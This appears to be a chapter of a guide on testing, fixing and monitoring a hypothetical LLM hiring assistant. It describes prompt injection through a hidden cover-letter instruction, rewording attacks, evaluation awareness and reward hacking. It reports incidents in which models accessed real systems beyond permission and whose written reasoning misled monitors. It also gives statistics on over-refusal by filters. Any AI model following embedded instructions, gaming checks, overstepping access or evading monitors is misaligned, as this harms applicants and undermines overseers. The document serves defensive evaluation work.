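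Angell and colleagues then used measurements from 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the set contained 309 requests in 25 wordings each, divided at random, so nearly every request in the 70% also appeared in the 30% in other wordings. The predicted part was also little more than twice as large as the measured part. Their other results are a reason for caution about unfamiliar inputs, because the most harmful of 25 rewordings of one request raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

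The hiring company would find either method hard to use. The sampling shortcut needs access to the model's weights, which a company that rents its model doesn't have. Without token probabilities, the company would have to run 1,000 applications perhaps 1,000 times each, which would cost far more than the 92,000 direct tests in the earlier table. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping inputs early if they are unlikely to reach the top ten. Even with that saving, a low forecast could simply mean that the test set had no workplace injuries in it, though a high one would be a good reason to delay release.

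## From a finding to a fix, and testing again

The hiring company now has three failures to repair, one from each kind of test:

- An unqualified applicant hid an instruction in a cover letter, and the assistant recommended an interview in seven of ten runs.
- In 200 pairs of applications that differed only in the name, 16 pairs led to an interview only for the man and 4 only for the woman.
- The assistant recommended someone who "was responsible for payroll" but rejected the same person when she "ran payroll".

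For each failure, the company has to find the cause, choose a repair, and check that the repair works on new cases without damaging anything else.

### Finding the cause

IMDA advises testers to break results down by category and then read the failures, because two unsafe outputs can come from different malfunctions. Reading them may also show that the judge's scoring was wrong, in which case the company should fix the judge rather than the assistant.

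For the cover letter, engineers look up the stored request and find that nothing marks where the applicant's text begins and ends. When they put the hidden instruction in ordinary black type, it works just as often. The main weakness is that the model follows instructions in the document it is assessing, so deleting hidden text would not fix it.

In the name test, the testers read the 16 applications that lost the interview under a woman's name and find a career break in 11 of them. The name seems to change how the assistant judges the break.

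In the payroll example, the company rewords 200 applications, and 22 recommendations change. When it supplies the same retrieved documents for both wordings, only 9 change, about as many as the 8 that change when it submits each application twice without rewording it. So most of the problem comes from retrieval, which searches with the applicant's words and sometimes fetches last year's job description.

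### What each repair reaches

As Google notes, test results can inform the decision to launch as well as repairs to the product. The main options differ in what they can fix:

| Repair | What it reaches | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Behaviour that the model can control when told to | Habits that persist despite the instruction |
| Input and output filters | Text that resembles known problems | Harm that looks like ordinary text, plus wrongly blocked requests |
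| Better retrieval | Errors caused by missing or outdated documents | Misreading of the right document |
| Removing attributes | Direct use of a name, photograph or age | Proxies such as languages, clubs and career breaks |
| Retraining or editing the model | Habits that appear across many prompts | Possible damage to other behaviour |
| Human review | Mistakes that a reviewer notices | Mistakes that look reasonable |
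| Not releasing | All harm from using the product | The faults of the existing process, such as tired recruiters |

### Repairing the harmful output

The study closest to the cover letter case is an audit of a résumé-screening system with four models. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, marked résumé text as material to assess, stated who could change the screening rules, and supplied each user's permissions separately. Compliance with instructions embedded in résumés fell from about 96% to below 6%, and with override requests from unauthorised staff from about 65% to 1%. The size of the improvement varied between models.

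An HR administrator may have the right to waive a requirement, so Roy and colleagues also checked whether the system still followed authorised requests. A repair that refused every override would pass the attack test but prevent administrators from waiving requirements. Roy and colleagues also found that the stated reasons could contradict the decision, sometimes even when the attack did not change the decision. The hiring company should therefore retest the summary as well as the recommendation.

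Sometimes the harmful request comes from the user. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, gave eight models 1,080 requests for help with research misconduct and 270 legitimate ones. When asked directly, the models identified 92% of the misconduct requests as misconduct, but they refused only 58%. Better recognition was therefore not the main thing they needed. The researchers tried two additions to the system prompt:

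| System prompt | Misconduct requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 58% | 2% |
| First state whether the request would assist misconduct | 87% | 6% |
| Follow ten listed principles of responsible research | 86% | 4% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. On the most disguised requests, the first addition raised refusals from 8.5% to 86% for DeepSeek V3.2, but only from 5.6% to 31% for Llama 4 Maverick. A company that changes its model cannot assume that an old instruction will still work.

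### Filters and wrongly refused requests

Suppose other employers adopt the hiring assistant, and it receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly stops 1% of the other requests:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

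Only about 9% of the blocked requests are attacks, because legitimate requests are so much more common. The same arithmetic applies to Meguimtsop and Acuna's instructions. If 100 of 100,000 requests were misconduct requests, adding the list of principles would make the model refuse 28 more of them, along with about 2,000 more legitimate requests. The number of legitimate requests refused in practice would probably be lower, since their legitimate requests came from the same scenarios as the harmful ones and were easier to confuse with them.

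*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) recommends adjusting a filter's threshold to balance missed attacks against wrongful blocks. If a stricter setting caught 99 attacks but stopped 3% of legitimate requests, each additional attack caught would come with about 500 more wrongful blocks. That may be worthwhile when the attacks seek help with weapons, but hardly when they involve cover letters. The same proceedings warn that safety filters often react wrongly to content about marginalised groups. A filter that blocked applicants who had volunteered for a disability charity would introduce a new bias, so the company should compare wrongful blocks across groups.

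Some filters do much better than 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer filter flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. That is 50 flagged requests per 100,000 instead of 380, including any real attacks. But the rate depends heavily on who is asking. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a filter of the earlier kind wrongly stopped 1.5% of questions in one chemistry test and 26% in a harder one. A low average across all users can therefore hide a rate that makes the product nearly unusable for specialists.

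When a request triggers the biology filter in Anthropic's model Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model instead of ending the conversation. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a better filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In testing, these changes reduced biology-related diversions by about 85%, although the filter still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

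Anthropic also checked that the new filter still generally reacts to harmful requests, but it gives no figures for how many the old and new versions miss, so readers cannot tell whether the new filter protects less well. *EmoRSS* (2026), which aims to reduce the refusals that emotional language provokes, does report both refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones, and it does not claim that its fix avoids any loss of safety.

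The hiring company can send flagged applications to a recruiter instead of rejecting them. The recruiter then has to read 999 extra applications that would otherwise have been wrongly blocked.

### Repairing the biased recommendation

The easiest fix to try is telling the model to ignore gender. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested such an instruction on five models with 60 résumés in a Japanese format. Résumés with women's names originally scored 0.16 points higher than those with men's names on a ten-point scale. With the instruction, the gap was 0.14 points, a change that was not statistically significant. They tried only one wording, but the four that Karvonen and Marks used in their realistic prompts did not prevent bias either.

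Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap in four of the five models Hoffstedde and colleagues tested. This was bound to happen, because the two versions differed only in the name. The result confirms that the name caused the gap, but it does not show that the models would treat real men and women equally. The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of requests when a privacy marker replaced the name, so the fix for bias created a new fault.

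Real applications contain clues to ethnicity and gender besides names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés without names that differed in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models inferred ethnicity and gender with high accuracy, and the best- and worst-treated groups differed by about 6 to 7 percentage points on average. Résumés suggesting Chinese or white men tended to do best. Asking the models for an explanation before their decision slightly increased the average gap, though the effect varied by model.

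Tan and colleagues found that languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, but deleting them can leave other clues. When Chen and Xiao (2026) gave all 620 résumés in *Beyond the Name* the same language entry, nine open-weight models still identified the applicant's background 76% of the time from descriptions of activities and interests. Yet any common effect on the suitability score was below 0.13 points out of 100, so a model can evidently guess someone's background without changing its score much. The two studies used different countries, models and clues, so they do not show how much bias remains after anonymisation. Deleting every clue would also remove useful evidence, such as an applicant's work as treasurer of a temple.

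Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal activity. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as men and women, and average its internal activity for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction that separates the groups.
3. While the model reads an application, shift its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups.

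After the edit, gaps that had reached 11 percentage points were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The researchers found the directions with artificial scenarios, but the edit still worked on real résumés. It also reduced the bias that college affiliations caused. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The hiring company rents its model and cannot edit it, but it could ask the supplier to.

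Other attempts have had worse side effects. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods to ten models of at most 7 billion parameters, each time targeting one kind of stereotype. Reducing that kind often increased another or made the model less coherent. These results are a good reason to retest every group after a repair. However, they are a poor guide to how much damage the methods would do to a current model, because the models tested were small and the bias benchmark, StereoSet, is known to define stereotypes too loosely.

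Human review may not catch the bias either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that preferred certain races. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026). The company could have recruiters record their own decision before they see the assistant's recommendation, and plant some wrong recommendations to find out how many the recruiters catch.

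If the company removes names and pronouns, the two versions in each original pair will be identical. The retest therefore needs pairs with clues to gender that remain after the fix, such as "maternity leave" and "paternity leave", or membership of a women's accounting network and of a general one.

### Repairing the unstable answer

In the payroll example, the company changes the retrieval step to look up the job description by vacancy number instead of searching with the applicant's words. About 9 in 200 recommendations should then change after rewording, down from 22, and most of those 9 changes should come from ordinary variation between runs.

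To reduce that variation, IMDA suggests lowering the temperature or using the system prompt to standardise how the model responds. At a lower temperature, however, a borderline applicant who used to get an interview in six runs out of ten may get one every time, while another who used to get an interview in four out of ten may never get one.

The answer format can also make results unstable. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between two résumés, most models strongly favoured the one listed first. One comparison gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. Roy and colleagues found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers. The company could therefore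 ask for a score and apply a fixed cut-off, then repeat the test that deletes a required qualification.

### Why a retest needs fresh cases

The cases that revealed a fault are useful for designing the fix, but they can no longer provide independent evidence that it works, because engineers may have fitted the fix to those cases. For example, a filter that blocks the exact phrases in 40 hostile cover letters will stop all 40 but may miss a new letter that is worded differently.

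Chance can mislead the company even if nobody writes such a narrow rule. Suppose engineers try ten new system prompts on the same 50 cases, and each case has a 10% chance of failing whichever prompt they use. On average, a typical prompt will fail five cases, but the best of the ten will fail only about two. The company would choose that prompt and report that failures had fallen from 10% to 4%. On 50 new cases, the chosen prompt would fail about five.

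The company should divide its cases before starting the repair. Engineers use one part to diagnose the fault and compare repairs, and someone else keeps the other part for a single final test. All variations of an application must stay in the same part, because otherwise the final test will contain near-copies of cases the engineers have seen. If the repair fails and they study the new failures, they can use those cases to design the next repair, but they need a fresh set for its final test.

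For the cover letter, the company first repeats the original attack ten times. If all ten attempts fail, the repair has clearly helped, but the result is still consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. Testers who have not seen the repair then write 60 new hostile letters and try each once. If none works, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 5% for letters of this kind, but defences that pass a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt.

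### Keeping failures as regression tests

After the repair, the company turns each confirmed failure into a regression test. It stores the application, the retrieved documents, the settings, the rule for an acceptable output and the number of runs. It also stores similar cases that the assistant should handle normally. For example, it keeps the hostile cover letter together with a letter from an honest applicant who used to investigate such attacks and quotes one of them. The second letter lets the company notice if a later change makes the assistant refuse her application.

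IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change, such as a new model, system prompt or feature. For scheduled reviews, a smaller targeted set may be enough, and user complaints can supply new test cases. Software can run these tests automatically. Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that IMDA launched, runs benchmark tests on applications, and IMDA is gradually adding the tests from its Starter Kit. A company can also add its own cases to the server that runs its unit tests after every change.

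Random variation complicates the pass rule. Suppose the company stores 100 cases, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any run even when nothing has changed. At least one will fail in 63% of test rounds, and engineers will start to ignore the alarm. If they rerun each failure and count it only when it happens twice, false alarms drop to about 1% of rounds. But a new fault that affects one run in ten will then go undetected 99% of the time. Requiring two failures is reasonable for a change in wording, but a single leaked phone number should be enough to stop the release.

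## How test conditions differ from real use

The repaired assistant passes its tests on new cases, and the company releases it. The results apply to the test conditions: certain applications, one version of the model, a copy of the database, and short exchanges. If real use differs, the failure rate can differ too. More tests under the same conditions reduce sampling error but don't correct for this difference.

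### Inputs unlike those of users

A failure rate is an average over different kinds of input, so it depends on how common each kind is. Suppose the hiring assistant has these rates of unfair summaries:

| Kind of application | Share of test set | Share in use | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard career | 20% | 70% | 1% |
| Career break | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| Foreign degree | 40% | 10% | 8% |

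The overall rate is 4.6% in the test but 2.1% in use. The company can correct for this by reweighting the results if it knows how often each kind of input occurs in use, but it cannot correct for kinds missing from the test set, such as photographs of handwritten letters. Test prompts that leave out realistic details can also hide bias. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, bias appeared only after they added a real company's description to a short prompt.

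*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of inputs matters for ChatGPT. The OpenAI researchers took anonymised conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a model awaiting release write the next reply. A model judge counted replies in which the model misbehaved, such as by deceiving the user about the use of tools. After the release, the same judge scored live conversations.

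The researchers compared this method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For types of prohibited content whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the logged conversations got the direction of the change right 92% of the time. Predictions from the challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Selection may be part of the reason. Some of the original failures were probably due to chance, so even an unchanged model would tend to do better on those prompts the second time.

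### Test items the model has already seen

If a test item was in the training data, the model may remember the answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model has seen 60 of the 200 questions in a test, and answers 95% of those correctly but only 70% of the others. It scores 77.5% on the test, but users who ask new questions will get correct answers 70% of the time. Testers can look for such a gap by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores.

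A developer can also inflate a model's score by training it on similar tasks, even if no test items leak. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives this as one reason for the gap between benchmark scores and real work, and compares it to teaching a student to the SAT. The hiring company's own test cases are safer because they are private, but only as long as its supplier doesn't train on the requests it receives.

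### Long conversations, tools and live data

In a conversation, each answer becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Even without that effect, an assistant that handles each turn correctly 99% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 turns without a mistake. *Context Rot* examined how performance also falls as inputs grow longer, according to *Kelly Hong*, Epoch AI's profile of the study's author. But in preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve predictions.

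Tools were harder to reproduce. A test usually replaces a live database or website with a stand-in, which may return tidier data or fail to change when the model acts on it. The largest error in their GPT-5.4 forecast concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, where a model exploits the way its work is scored. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

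To find the cause, the researchers also reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. This kept the model and the kind of conversation the same as in live use, so any remaining difference had to come from the rebuilt environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The software around a model can also greatly affect its measured ability. An October 2026 EconoTimes article reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark operator's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for the supplier's own system. A hiring assistant has different software again, so neither score predicts what the model will do there.

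### Updates and changing users

Suppliers can change a model without changing its name, as Abraham and Bucknall documented, so a test result may describe a version that is no longer in use. The mix of inputs can also change. If the hiring company starts advertising abroad, foreign degrees might rise to 40% of applications, with standard careers at 50% and career breaks at 10%. The rate of unfair summaries would then rise from 2.1% to 4.0% with no change to the assistant.

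Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more during a single model's deployment than when the next model replaced it. OpenAI updated the system prompt during these deployments, so the researchers could not tell how much of the variation came from users. Whatever the cause, a company that tests only when it changes models could miss these shifts.

### When a model recognises a test

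Fictional names, unusually clean data or an odd request can distinguish a test from real use. If a model detects these cues and behaves more carefully, the test will understate its failure rate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models examined internally represent the difference between test prompts and ordinary ones. A simple classifier trained on their internal activity could tell the two apart, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models contain the information, but doesn't establish that it affects their answers.

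Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But in 2025 other researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so such behaviour is at least possible. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the evaluation.

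Real conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely with logged conversations as in live use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. The hiring company can also use real applications with the identifying details replaced. Showing the model a pair of identical résumés together is a poor choice, because the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit usually described such requests as tests of bias.

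### Benchmark scores and real work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its own employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff grade the results by hand, using the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, according to Hong and colleagues.

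*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the successors of the two models named in its title. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still produce work that an employer would send back.

An index can also hide differences between models, because it averages over different abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows this for the earlier versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to Fable 5.1's 164 and led in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering, by 167 to 164.

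Benchmark tasks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks in three such benchmarks as well defined and relatively self-contained. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment. It allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A test with a fixed answer key would rarely expose this kind of misjudgement.

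Epoch's averages are only a rough guide to which model is better. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round had 11 tasks. If all of them count equally, a 50-point difference on one task moves the average by about 4.5 points. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design, but rates it poor at software engineering. A company choosing between models should therefore test them on its own work.

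### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so the supposedly simulated tests reached real companies' systems.

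A sentence in a prompt cannot replace isolating the test environment. The prompts did not state which systems the models were allowed to access. When Anthropic replayed part of one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 continued to interact with the real system in about 69% of runs. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but an explicit note that access was prohibited reduced the figure to zero.

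Anthropic puts some of the blame on the environment, but it also judges that the models were reckless and, in some cases, explained away evidence that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated, and its behaviour changed little as signs that they were real grew clearer, until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic suspects that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when unsure, because many training environments are simulations.

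Pre-release tests had not warned of behaviour this severe. None had combined conflicting signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |

In every harmful run, the model's output had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. These figures may therefore overstate what the models would do if they believed the systems were real. An automated tester was also trying to provoke them. Recognising the test seems to have made the models behave worse here, although the usual worry is that it makes them behave better. Testers therefore cannot assume that recognition always biases results in the same direction.

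Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to conduct an attack and the released product has additional safeguards. The incidents show that a model may act on a belief about its surroundings that the testers never checked, but they don't provide a failure rate for a product like the hiring assistant. The original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic is now adding tests with thousands of turns.

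### The Singapore Airlines search assistant

An assistant on Singapore Airlines' website uses the airline's documents to answer travel questions. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes an outside test that the airline arranged with IMDA. The main remaining risk was a wrong or incomplete answer, for example about travel requirements.

Resaro used 2,800 questions. Language models wrote about two-thirds of them. The rest were questions from the airline's internal tests, altered with synonyms and misspellings to resemble real typing. A model split each answer and its reference answer into separate claims, and a judge compared the two lists. Suppose the reference has four claims and the assistant makes five, of which three match. Precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. Resaro combined them in the F1 score:

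F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

Three further measures helped locate the fault by showing whether the assistant had retrieved irrelevant documents, missed necessary ones, or made claims that the documents did not support.

Adding misspellings brings a test closer to real use, but somebody at the airline still thought of each question. Passengers may ask about a new route, and a reference answer goes out of date when a baggage rule changes. Resaro therefore recommends testing after release even if nobody has changed the application. Testers should collect live questions that differ as much as possible from the original set and write reference answers for them. This is a good way to find blind spots, but the airline would also need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, because the collected questions are chosen to be unusual. Resaro publishes no scores,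 so the case offers a useful method but no evidence that the assistant is accurate.

### Trials, logs and monitoring

A trial with real users can show how people respond to an application, which no stored test case can. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests an assistant that handles problems with payment cards. Simulated customers first talk to each candidate version, with invented data in place of the bank's systems. Promising versions then go to an A/B test, which compares two versions on real customers.

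In one trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points with a new assistant, and a satisfaction score rose by 36.69 points. The new assistant also handled more kinds of request than the old one, so careful screening may not explain the whole gain. A later change of model raised the share by another 8.82 points, with no significant change in satisfaction. Simulated customers could not have supplied these satisfaction scores. The simulation ranked versions usefully, and its scores correlated highly with live ones, but the comparison covered only four versions.

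Resaro points out that users seldom know the correct answer, so their feedback is a poor measure of accuracy. Live trials also expose people to failures, so the hiring company could start with a silent trial, in which the assistant assesses every real application but recruiters decide without seeing its recommendations. Only a later trial, in which recruiters see the recommendations, could show whether they start to follow them uncritically.

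Tests built from logged requests can reveal failures that nobody thought to write a test for. Williams and colleagues found that their method would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. It was less useful where little had changed. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it did not significantly outperform assuming that each rate would stay the same. Their logs also left out business customers, requests from other software, and conversations with attachments, which would make up most of a hiring assistant's traffic.

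A company without its own logs can try public collections, which gave weaker but still informative predictions. The collections need cleaning first. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes of activity in one of them, WildChat-4.8M, much of it not real conversation, and therefore excludes all data from September 2024 onwards.

Sampling live traffic measures the failure rate among current users. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of the assistant's 10,000 summaries, and recruiters find 30 of them unfair. They also read a random 300 of the 9,900 unflagged summaries and find three unfair ones, which suggests about 99 among all 9,900. The estimated failure rate is 1.3%, and reading only the flagged summaries would have missed roughly three-quarters of the failures. The estimate is rough because three cases in 300 are compatible with anything from about 20 to 290 unflagged failures.

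Monitors also need to be checked on live data. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) warns that a detector's probabilities may not carry over from test data to real traffic. Routinely reading real conversations would show whether they do, but it exposes private information, so the company should limit who can read the conversations and how long it keeps them. A model's excuses can also mislead a monitor. In the most serious incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning. In another incident, however, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not mentioned it, so it is worth running a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

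Incident reports show the actual harm and the combinations of circumstances that testers did not imagine. They give no failure rate because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. It also revised its first explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and in September it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. The hiring company should keep the full record of each incident so that it can revise its first explanation.

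Scheduled retesting can detect changes that the supplier has not announced. It is most informative alongside a random sample of live traffic:

| | Live failure rate steady | Live failure rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Results on stored cases steady | No sign of a change | Applicants or their documents have probably changed |
| Results on stored cases worse | The fault may affect inputs that are rare in use | The application has probably changed |

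If results on the stored cases get worse, engineers can rerun the cases with an earlier dated version of the model, if the supplier still offers one, and separately with the company's previous system prompt. This helps show whether the supplier's change or the company's caused the decline.
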